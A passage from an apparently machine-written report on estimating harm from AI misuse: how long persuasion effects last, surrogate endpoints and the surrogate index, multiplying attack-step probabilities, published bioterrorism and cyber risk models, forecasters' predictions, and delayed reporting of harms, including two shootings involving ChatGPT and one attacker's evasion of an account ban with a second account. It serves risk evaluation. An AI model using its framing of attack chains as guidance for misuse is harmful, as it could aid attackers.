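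Researchers can also observe later stages sooner by letting people start in the middle. The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing a task into independent segments, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next. In the Active Site trial, this would mean giving everyone healthy cells for the virus task on the day it is released. More people would then attempt that task, and researchers would learn where the model helps. In a real project, however, only people who succeed at the earlier stages reach the later ones, and they are likely to be more skilled or persistent than the average participant. Multiplying the success rates of separate segments could therefore give the wrong success rate for the whole project. A developer could use segments to identify which stages deserve a longer trial, then run that trial with fewer people.

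### Effects that fade after the conversation

A laboratory trial may miss successes that come after it ends. Studies of persuasion have the reverse problem, because a change of mind is often greatest just after a conversation and may be gone a few months later. Researchers can check whether the change lasted relatively cheaply, by contacting participants again and asking the same questions.

In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in Science that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect was just as strong two months later. The model was arguing for an accurate view, which is the opposite of misuse, but the study showed that a single conversation can change a firmly held belief for at least two months.

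Later studies mostly found that effects faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models talk with UK adults and argue for a position on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In a follow-up a month later, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained for one set of chats and 42% for another.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, and measured the effects again months later. Immediately after the conversation, AI had moved people's views by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and human persuaders had moved them by 7.3. Five to ten months later, the effects were 1.9 and 0.4 points, about 15% and 5% of their original sizes. The ratio of the AI effect to the human effect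 had risen from 1.8 to almost 5, while the difference had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The larger ratio is not a reason for greater concern, because so little of either effect remained.

Together, these results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. If people kept losing the same share of the effect each month as they lost in the first month of the 2025 study, only about 1% would remain after five months, much less than in the 2026 result. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from a single follow-up.

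In an experiment with 1,104 Democrats, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy made participants feel warmer towards Republicans. Most of this effect faded within a week. The remaining effect seemed concentrated among the most extreme participants, but the planned test of whether they differed from the rest was not significant.

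In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most effects of conversations with AI also did not last, but talking to a supposed political opponent who agreed with the participant had a lasting effect on how far apart people's positions on issues were. A measurement of only the immediate result would not have shown which kind of conversation had the more durable effect.

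Some effects may also appear late. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports signs that people who have to argue against their own view get better at seeing the other side only after some time. Psychologists call this kind of delayed effect a *sleeper effect*. The result comes from an exploratory analysis and, according to the paper, needs to be confirmed in a larger sample, so it is mainly a reason to measure more than once.

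The result of any follow-up also depends on who responds. Suppose a conversation moves 1,000 people by 10 points on average, and 600 of them answer again later. If those 600 still show an effect of 4 points but the effect has disappeared among the other 400, the true average is 2.4 points. That means 24% of the original effect remains, not the 40% calculated from respondents alone. Researchers can compare the early answers of people who return with those of people who don't, although this cannot reveal a difference that developed afterwards. They should also check whether equal shares of the treatment and control groups return, since a model that annoys some people might drive away the ones it failed to persuade.

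### From a belief to a harmful act

Even if a false or hateful belief persists for months, it harms other people only when someone acts on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured how much participants supported a petition after a conversation about it, and whether they signed it when given the chance. AI increased signing, but the combinations of model and type of conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the model with the most lasting effect on beliefs will also lead to the largest number of harmful acts.

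Violence and fraud require much more of a person than signing a petition, which is easy and legal. Most people who come to hold an extreme view never attack anyone. To estimate expected harm from a change in belief, an evaluator would need to know how much the change raises the chance of a harmful act, which a two-point shift on a survey scale doesn't show. The average can also hide an important difference, because a two-point shift could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a great deal.

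Even a belief that lasts only a day may lead someone to do something irreversible. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on donations about four and a half months later, but people had already given the money. If the recipient had been a fraudster, victims who later changed their minds would still have lost their money. For harms of this kind, evaluators should measure what people do in the first hours as well as what they believe months later.

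The effects of technical help may last much longer than those of persuasion. Someone persuaded of an opinion can drift back to the old one, but the clerk can reread his saved chats in June, and he keeps the access or equipment he obtained in April even if he forgets how he got it. His skills might fade without practice. Researchers could measure how much by inviting participants back two months after a laboratory trial, which is about the gap between the clerk's last chat and his attack, and asking them to repeat a task with their notes but without the model. If those who had used a model could still do more than those who hadn't, its help would have lasted that long.

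## Can early results stand in for harm that nobody can wait for?

No trial of misuse can run until the harm occurs, so evaluators have to infer it from something they can observe earlier. They often do this informally. If people with a model write better attack plans, an evaluator will worry more about attacks, but how much more depends on a link between plans and attacks that nobody has measured. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they cannot wait for patients to die or have strokes. They use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early, measurable outcome that stands in for the later one, and they know from experience that this can go badly wrong.

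### Surrogates in medicine

Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as an example of an accepted surrogate endpoint. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had shown that it reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. Companies testing a new blood pressure drug therefore only had to show that it lowered blood pressure.

Irregular heartbeats turned out to be a misleading surrogate, although they once looked equally good. Heart-attack survivors with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients for whom it worked to take either the drug or a placebo. In the comparison covering two of the drugs,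 encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo, so the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs even though they had suppressed the extra beats.

Extra beats did predict death. But the drugs also affected survival in another way, apparently by provoking fatal rhythm disturbances, and counting extra beats could not detect this effect. A surrogate therefore has to do more than correlate with the later outcome.

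The statistician Ross Prentice set out what more it has to do in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint too. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, his main condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment should not help us predict the outcome. This condition did not hold in CAST, because the suppression of irregular heartbeats meant something different in a patient who was still taking the drug.

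In practice, researchers often use four checks, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists for a study of multiple sclerosis. The treatment must significantly improve both the surrogate and the true endpoint, and the two must correlate. The treatment's effect on the true endpoint must also stop being significant after adjustment for the surrogate. A small study can pass that last check because it has too few patients to detect the remaining effect. Even so, *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

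For the clerk, the surrogate might be the quality of his plan after two days. It would meet Prentice's condition only if two people with equally good plans had the same chance of shutting down the hospital, even if only one of them had used a model. That seems unlikely, because the person with the model can go back to it when the plan fails.

### Predicting the later outcome from past cases

A single early outcome rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction, using two sets of data. In the trial, researchers know who received the treatment and what happened early on, but not the later outcome. In records of past cases, they know the early and later outcomes but not the treatment. The method has three steps:

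1. In the past cases, fit the later outcome Y to the early outcomes S and to people's background characteristics X. The predicted value, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], is the *surrogate index*.
2. Use this fit to calculate μ for every person in the trial.
3. Subtract the control group's average μ from the treated group's. If people were randomly assigned, the difference estimates the treatment's effect on Y.

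Phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords, is a possible application. Imagine that a company has records of past campaigns, including the money lost within six months. In these records, each click on a link goes with $40 of losses and each password entered with a further $600. In a trial, participants write messages with or without a language model, and researchers send them to staff who have agreed to take part in security tests. Per 1,000 messages, the model raises clicks from 50 to 90 and passwords from 10 to 15. The predicted increase in losses is

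40 × $40 + 5 × $600 = $4,600

per 1,000 messages, and the researchers have the figure within days.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) summarises the assumptions behind the method. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same background characteristics, who received the treatment is unrelated to how they would have done anyway. Random assignment ensures this. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early outcomes together. *Comparability* means that people with the same background and early outcomes have the same average later outcomes in the trial as in the past cases.

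In the phishing example, surrogacy fails if the model also helps criminals exploit the stolen passwords, since that adds losses without adding clicks or passwords. Comparability fails if banks have become quicker at blocking transfers, because a stolen password would then lead to smaller losses than before. Athey and colleagues show that such failures cannot be detected from the two datasets alone, because neither one records both the treatment and the later outcome for the same person.

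Surrogacy is usually more plausible with several early outcomes than with one. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying anything. An index fitted to clicks on informative advertisements would overestimate sales from clickbait, and adding the time people spend on the website would reduce the error. The phishing trial could have the same problem. Suppose the model's messages raise clicks from 50 to 90 but passwords stay at 10. The index with both measures predicts $1,600 of extra losses. If one click in five led to a password in the past, an index with clicks alone would assign $160 of losses to each click and predict $6,400.

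The method has done fairly well where researchers could check it. Athey and colleagues used a job-training experiment at four sites in California with nine years of results. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from the other three. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and public aid gave estimates close to the actual long-term effects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, predicted results at day 63 from the first 14 days of experiments at Netflix. About 95% of the statistical conclusions matched those from the 63-day data. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day data showed to be improvements. In a study of misuse, the missed effects would be increases in harm.

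Both tests used ordinary customers or jobseekers. Attackers who do well early may differ from other attackers in ways that no record contains. In a hypothetical set of past records, 10% of people with a workable plan after two weeks eventually succeeded, compared with 1% of the others. If a model raises the share with a workable plan from 20% to 60%, the index predicts 3.6 more successes per 100 people. But people who produced a plan without help were probably more determined, and determination also gets people through later setbacks. If determination explains half of the gap in success rates, the better plans add only 1.8 successes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes lead to overestimates. Hidden causes can even produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which the early outcome improves while the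 later one gets worse.

For most serious misuse, the method fails earlier, because there is too little past data to fit. Fraud and phishing are common enough to provide that data, although the records leave out many losses. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost. The larger figure covers more countries and includes spending on defence, so unreported crime explains only part of the gap.

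Attacks that kill large numbers of people are rare, and researchers could not fit an index to the few known cases alone. They would also need data on people who had a promising plan and gave up, which hardly anyone records. Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of indices that have correctly predicted long-term results in several studies. Security researchers could start one for fraud, but they need another method for mass-casualty attacks.

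### Multiplying the steps

Analysts can instead divide the misuse chain into steps, estimate the chance of getting past each one, and multiply the chances. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Obtaining materials or access | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Carrying out the work | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| The harmful act | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.17 |
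| All four steps | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8 |

A trial of planning would find a ratio of about 1.2 and a trial of practical work a ratio of 2, so either would understate the overall increase. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides up this kind of increase by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. By that method, AI helps most with the practical work, which accounts for 68% of the increase here, compared with 17% for planning and 15% for the harmful act.

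Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. If AI raises P from about 0.7% to 2% and also encourages more people to try, so that attempts rise from 100 to 150, expected successes rise from 0.7 to 3.0 a year, a factor of 4.2.

The formula also leaves out time. If its probabilities apply only to people who keep going, the analyst has to multiply the result by the chance that they do. In the earlier example, 45% of projects lasted the 26 weeks they needed without AI, and 78% lasted the 8 weeks they needed with it. Including these figures gives overall probabilities of 0.33% without AI and 1.6% with it, so the ratio rises from 2.8 to 4.8. If the step probabilities already allow for people giving up, this adjustment would count dropouts twice.

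#### A step that nobody can pass

If nobody can obtain the necessary access, the overall chance is zero however much AI helps with the other steps. With a 1% chance of access, AI still multiplies the overall chance by 2.8, but only from 0.024% to 0.067%. Even perfect help with the other three steps could not raise it above 1%. This is a good reason to look for the hardest step before paying for a trial of an easier one.

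It is easy to be too confident that a step is impassable. If there is a one in ten chance that access is possible after all, with the original probability of 0.3, the overall chance with AI is 0.2% and not zero. There may also be several ways through. Two independent routes with chances of 0.2 and 0.125 give

1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.125) = 0.3.

Closing the better route would lower the overall chance with AI from 2.0% to 0.8%, but attackers could still use the other one.

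AI might also make a previously impossible step possible. If the practical work cannot succeed without AI and has a 1% chance of success with it, the overall ratio is infinite, even though the chance of a successful attack is only 0.1%.

#### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of dependent steps gives the exact probability of completing them all, by the chain rule, if each probability applies only to people who have passed every earlier step. Anterola and colleagues and Murray and colleagues define their probabilities this way. Errors arise when an analyst takes probabilities from separate groups of people, for example from a trial that lets everyone start at a middle step.

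To see how large the error can be, suppose that one person in five is skilled. Without AI, skilled people have a 42% chance of completing the practical work and a 90% chance of succeeding at the harmful act. For everyone else, the chances are 2% and 15%. These average to the 10% and 30% in the table. But most people who complete the practical work are skilled, so 78% of those who reach the final step succeed at it. The overall chance is then 1.9% rather than 0.72%.

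If AI adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of succeeding at the work and 5 points to their chance of succeeding at the act, the averages again match the table, at 20% and 35%. The overall chance of an attack rises to 3.4%, which is 1.8 times the chance without AI. AI gets more unskilled people through the work, but they often fail afterwards, so the success rate at the final step falls from 78% to 59%. An analyst who multiplied the averages would underestimate the chance of an attack both with and without AI, and would overestimate the ratio between them as 2.8.

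Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores correlation between stages and does not adjust the probabilities for the type of attacker. One remedy is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked variables, which could include skill, where the probability of each variable depends on those that lead into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks partly because analysts can update the experts' initial guesses as observations come in. Analysts would still need to estimate how strongly skill affects each step, which a trial could help them do by following the same people from one step to the next.

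### Two published models

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model of this kind for one scenario, an epidemic started deliberately by an individual or very small group. He starts with the number of people at different levels of scientific education. He then estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would be caught or stopped, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

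Righetti ties the model to results that evaluators could in principle obtain. In his main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a complex virus by 10 percentage points, and experts judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

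A trial could supply only some of these inputs. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of capable graduates who would try in a given year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Without that doubling, AI would add about half as many attempts among graduates. No uplift trial measures whether people would want to attack anyone, so much of the estimate would still be a judgment even after a perfect trial.

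Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a sixfold increase. This is close to Righetti's factor of about 7, but they had seen his analysis, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent.

Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a numerical threshold for biological risk because they consider the public evidence too limited. Their reluctance is reasonable for a threshold regulators might enforce. Righetti's figures are still useful for deciding what to study next, because readers can change one assumption and see how much the result changes.

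There is more evidence about cyberattacks. Murray, of the research organisation SaferAI, and colleagues built nine models of attacks, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They based the figures for attacks without AI on threat intelligence and past cases, then asked experts how each figure would change if an AI model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a range for every answer. A computer drew values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of total risk.

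In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025. None of the four factors was consistently the most important. But human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts for this, and nine took part. For the other scenarios, a language model simulated five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

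Where the researchers could compare human experts' estimates with the language model's, the experts predicted much larger increases in risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, AI even appeared to reduce risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to an assumption in the language model's estimates that AI tools could mislead attackers, and partly to the estimates' narrow ranges. If a baseline includes a small chance of very large damage and the later estimate leaves it out, the average falls even if nothing has become safer. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the pattern across scenarios should also be treated with caution.

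The mapping from benchmarks to steps is another weak point. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for some steps, such as deceiving an employee, so they used scores on technical tasks instead. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered only one step of an attack on a large company, and only attackers who already had access to the model's full capabilities. A complete risk model needs many such estimates, and an error in any of them affects the total.

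### How forecasters connected a trial to an outbreak

Experts' judgments fill most of the gaps in these models, so it matters how good those judgments are. The Forecasting Research Institute tested some of them against the Active Site laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the trial's main result before they knew it.

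| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virology experts knew the laboratory work best and were furthest from the result, but with groups this small, the differences between groups could be due to chance. The whole panel's error is more striking, because 4 successes among 77 people would be very unlikely if the true success rate were 27%. The evidence against the panel is weaker on uplift itself, because its two medians imply a ratio of about 2.3, which lies inside the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

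The institute also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Respondents then considered a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Given this fivefold uplift, the median forecast for an outbreak was 0.7%, slightly more than double the original forecast.

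Why would a fivefold increase in success only double the risk? The survey's definition includes accidents, such as a leak from a laboratory, as well as attacks. If a third of the original risk came from people whose success rate rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would be

(1/3) × 5 + 2/3 = 2.3

times as high, which matches the forecast. That share is only an illustration, and the forecasters may have reasoned quite differently. They were also saying how they would revise their beliefs after seeing a result, which is not the same as estimating what the extra skill would cause. Someone might raise the forecast because a fivefold uplift shows that AI is advancing faster than expected in general.

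Parry and colleagues asked respondents again three months later, after showing them the trial's real results. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So forecasters treated the trial as relevant to the risk, but most thought other things mattered too. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, and agreement reached this way can make a shared mistake harder to notice.

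Repeating the trial with newer models would help. After learning the trial's results, the panel expected 7% of people with models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a new trial found 25%, the panel would need to revise both its outbreak forecast and its understanding of how novices learn.

### Can harmless tasks predict harmful ones?

Trials cannot use the dangerous task itself, so researchers use a harmless *proxy task* that resembles it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test the resemblance. Researchers would describe each task with 18 numbers between 0 and 1, for things like the expertise, equipment and time it requires. They would calculate how similar two tasks are, then check across many pairs whether uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target.

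The standard for passing this test is unclear. In the main text, the proxy must have an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that it explains more than a quarter of the variation in the target. In the appendix, the recommended minimum is a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. To tell such a weak correlation from zero with 80% power, researchers would need about 120 pairs of tasks, with an uplift study for each task. A correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to the stricter standard, would take about 30 pairs.

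In a worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues use a harmless laboratory protocol as a proxy for a plan to acquire dangerous materials. They calculate a similarity of 0.78 between the two tasks and an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They chose the coefficients for illustration, but the same formula gives a 68% chance of validity even when two tasks have no similarity. The tasks in the example also differ most on features related to risk, which a single similarity score can hide. The proxy scores 0.9 for ease of detection and 0.2 for potential scale of harm, while the target scores 0.3 and 0.8.

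Even with better coefficients, the central problem would remain: the test needs measured uplift on the target task, and nobody can measure that when the target is a serious attack. Researchers could validate proxies against harmless tasks and assume the relationship holds for harmful ones, but this is the comparability assumption again, with no past cases to support it.

Evaluators could test the link between early and late results on harmless projects. For example, people without security training could spend six months building and repairing a difficult computer network, some with help from a model. If the quality of their plans after two days did not predict who finished, evaluators would have a strong reason to distrust two-day planning trials. If plan quality predicted who finished equally well in both groups, such trials would be more credible, at least for projects of that kind.

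### Can benchmark scores predict uplift?

Human trials take months and developers release models faster than that, so Vaccaro and colleagues also want to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ.

Each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and researchers would estimate the coefficients from earlier uplift trials. Developers could then check a minor new version with little effort. They would run human trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift exceeded a threshold.

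There is not yet enough data to fit such a formula well. Vaccaro and colleagues' collection of studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from five sources. Anthropic's original report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a ratio of 2.1 for planning how to acquire biological weapons. A later study of the same kind of task found 1.5 for that model. The model's benchmark scores cannot explain the difference, which presumably comes from the participants, the scoring or chance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work, and a single regression across them would make that comparison.

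Benchmarks also change in meaning over time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that test questions can leak into training data, and that a benchmark becomes a worse measure once developers try to score well on it. Even a score unaffected by these problems may not show how much a model helps people. For example, o3 scored high on virology questions, but the Active Site trial found no significant gain for novices in its core tasks.

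The proposal is still a sensible way to decide where to spend limited money. A high predicted uplift is a good reason to run a trial, but a low prediction shouldn't excuse a developer from running any. The formula will miss a danger when a new model helps people in a way that earlier models did not. Developers could guard against this by choosing some of their spot checks at random from models with low predictions.

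### How to state the uncertainty

A trial that finds no significant difference does not by itself show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen in advance. The Active Site trial ruled out a fivefold uplift on its core tasks within eight weeks, but not a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. A test with that limit would miss the increase in the four-step example, where AI nearly triples the risk. Evaluators should therefore base the limit on the expected harm they are willing to accept.

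Errors accumulate when probabilities are multiplied. If the last three probabilities in the example without AI could each be too high or too low by a factor of 2, the overall chance could be anywhere from 0.09% to 5.8%. If the three errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel, and a range from about 0.2% to 2.4% is more realistic. The ratio between the columns may be much less uncertain than either total, because some errors, such as one in the chance of obtaining access, affect both totals equally. Analysts should give separate ranges for the ratio and the absolute risk.

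Reporting only the median risk can also understate expected harm, which depends on the mean. If an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the annual risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 1.1%, which is 11 times as high.

Readers should be able to see which figures come from a trial, which come from judgment, and what kind of attacker each applies to. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate results for different groups of users. It notes that a well-equipped organisation may gain little in relative terms, but that a small improvement still makes it considerably more dangerous. Results for novices provide little evidence about how much such an organisation gains or how much more dangerous it becomes.

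*Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* recommends that researchers continue to record deaths from cancer even when they use an earlier outcome. Misuse evaluators cannot record the eventual harm within a trial, but they can publish dated forecasts before a model's release that give the probability of each step in an attack. Investigators who later reconstruct a real attack can then check which step the evaluators got wrong.

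## How can harm be counted after release, when reports arrive late?

Once people are using a model, investigators can count actual harm as well as predict it. But they learn the facts about an attack slowly and in pieces, and they may need months to find out that the attacker used a model.

### Two shootings

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded at least five others. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old student, who has pleaded not guilty. The charges have not yet been tried, and his trial begins on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*.

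Prosecutors gave journalists the ChatGPT logs of the suspect in the FSU shooting. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) counts more than 13,000 messages between him and the chatbot since March 2024, while Mother Jones counts more than 6,600 that he sent in the 12 months before the attack. About a year before the shooting, he asked whether the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing could have been justified. ChatGPT replied that such attacks never are, and he answered that he believed political violence was justified. Three months before the shooting, he was writing about loneliness and despair, and one month before, he asked about earlier mass shootings. He sent his last message about three minutes before the shooting began.

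The lags in this one case therefore range from three minutes to about a year. The relevant lag is a few minutes if only the final answers helped him, but much longer if months of conversation strengthened his intention. Those conversations could also have weakened it, since ChatGPT repeatedly suggested crisis lines and other support. CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role* reports that, according to OpenAI, the chatbot gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage harm.

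On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*). Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account, and OpenAI closed it in June 2025 after human review. The company did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

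Other claims about the case are in dispute. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leadership refused. Weichel notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) that no court has tested this. WLRN reports in *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026) that the attacker had told ChatGPT about plans for the attack. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's version of events, unless the plans appeared only in the second account or seemed too vague to be credible.

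About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, but she kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account. An analyst who assumed her use ended with the June ban would get the lag between use and attack wrong, and would also count her use as two separate cases if the second account appeared in the data.

The expected delay also affected OpenAI's decision. In June 2025 the company referred a case to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). An attack eight months away is hardly imminent, though the risk may be credible. OpenAI had reasons for caution, since an unannounced police visit can distress an innocent person and invade their privacy. It has since revised its criteria to allow for dangerous users who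 never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary says the company would now refer the June account under these criteria.

### Harm by date of output and by date of harm

The *reporting delay* is the time between a harm and the first report that links it to a model. It depends on who has to receive the report. In the Florida case, OpenAI says it identified the suspect's account in late April 2025, within two weeks of the attack, and told the police. The state's attorney general announced an investigation of ChatGPT's role almost a year after the attack. In the Canadian case, the public learned of the ban after ten days. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that further conversations from the months before the attack came out only in November 2026. A database that requires the contents of the chats would therefore record the attack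 much later than one that requires only the existence of an account.

Analysts can count each harm under the date it occurred or the date of the model output that contributed to it. Counting by date of harm shows how much damage people suffered in a given period, while counting by date of output shows how dangerous a given version of a model was. The two counts can differ sharply after safeguards change.

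Suppose that each quarter of a model's use leads to 10 harms, of which four occur in the same quarter, four in the next and two in the one after. If the developer completely fixes the safeguards on 1 October, earlier outputs still lead to six harms between October and December and two between January and March. The quarterly count by date of harm would therefore fall by only 40% in the first three months after the fix. If the developer instead replaces a harmless model with this dangerous one on 1 October, the count rises to 4, then 8, then 10, so for its first three months the new model would seem less than half as dangerous as it is.

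Counting by date of output assigns each harm to the right period, but the latest period always looks too good because its harms have had the least time to occur and be recorded. Epidemiologists call this *right truncation*. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* explains that it can make an epidemic seem to decline when recent cases just haven't been reported yet. Most users of such data either leave them uncorrected or drop the latest weeks. Dropping the latest period is safe for a chart of flu cases, but for AI it could exclude every model now in use.

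When someone uses a chatbot over a long period, the case has no single output date. The Florida suspect's chats began in March 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-4o that May, so the case may well involve more than one model. Analysts could divide a case among periods according to how much each exchange helped, but they would have to judge thousands of messages. It is simpler to file the case under the date of the first relevant exchange, which doesn't change if the user comes back, and to note the date of the last one beside it.

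### The insurers' method

Insurance companies have long had to estimate harm that nobody has reported yet. People often report accidents late, so at any time a company knows about only some of the claims it will have to pay, as *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) explains. The company still has to set aside money for the rest, which insurers call claims *incurred but not reported*. Epidemiologists have borrowed the insurers' methods, and *Nowcast-It* traces their use from HIV/AIDS to Ebola and COVID-19.

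The best-known method, the *chain ladder*, uses the growth of earlier totals to estimate how much recent ones will grow. Suppose investigators have linked 27 harms to a model's outputs from three quarters: 10 from the first, 12 from the second and five from the third. They know when each report arrived, so they can arrange the running totals in a triangle.

| Quarter of output | Reported by the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later |
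|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Second | 6 | 12 | not yet known |
| Third | 5 | not yet known | not yet known |

Let C(i, j) be the number of harms from quarter i in column j of the table. *On the impact of outliers in loss reserving* (2022) gives the formula for the growth factor from one column to the next:

f(j) = sum of C(i, j+1) / sum of C(i, j),

where both sums cover only the quarters for which both columns are known. The calculation takes three steps:

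1. From the first column to the second, reports grew from 4 + 6 = 10 to 8 + 12 = 20, so the first growth factor is 2.
2. From the second column to the third, only the first quarter is known. Its reports grew from 8 to 10, so the second factor is 1.25.
3. The first quarter's total stays at 10. The second quarter's estimated total is 12 × 1.25 = 15, and the third quarter's is 5 × 2 × 1.25 = 12.5.

The estimated total for all three quarters is 37.5 harms. Investigators have seen 27 of them, so 10.5, or 28%, are still missing from the record.

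If the developer had installed new safeguards at the start of the third quarter, they would appear from the raw counts to have cut harm by 58%, from 12 to 5. The estimated totals fall by only 17%, from 15 to 12.5. An analyst could get the same 17% by comparing the quarters at the same age, since the first column has six reports for the second quarter and five for the third. Anyone comparing two versions of a model can make this check without a formula.

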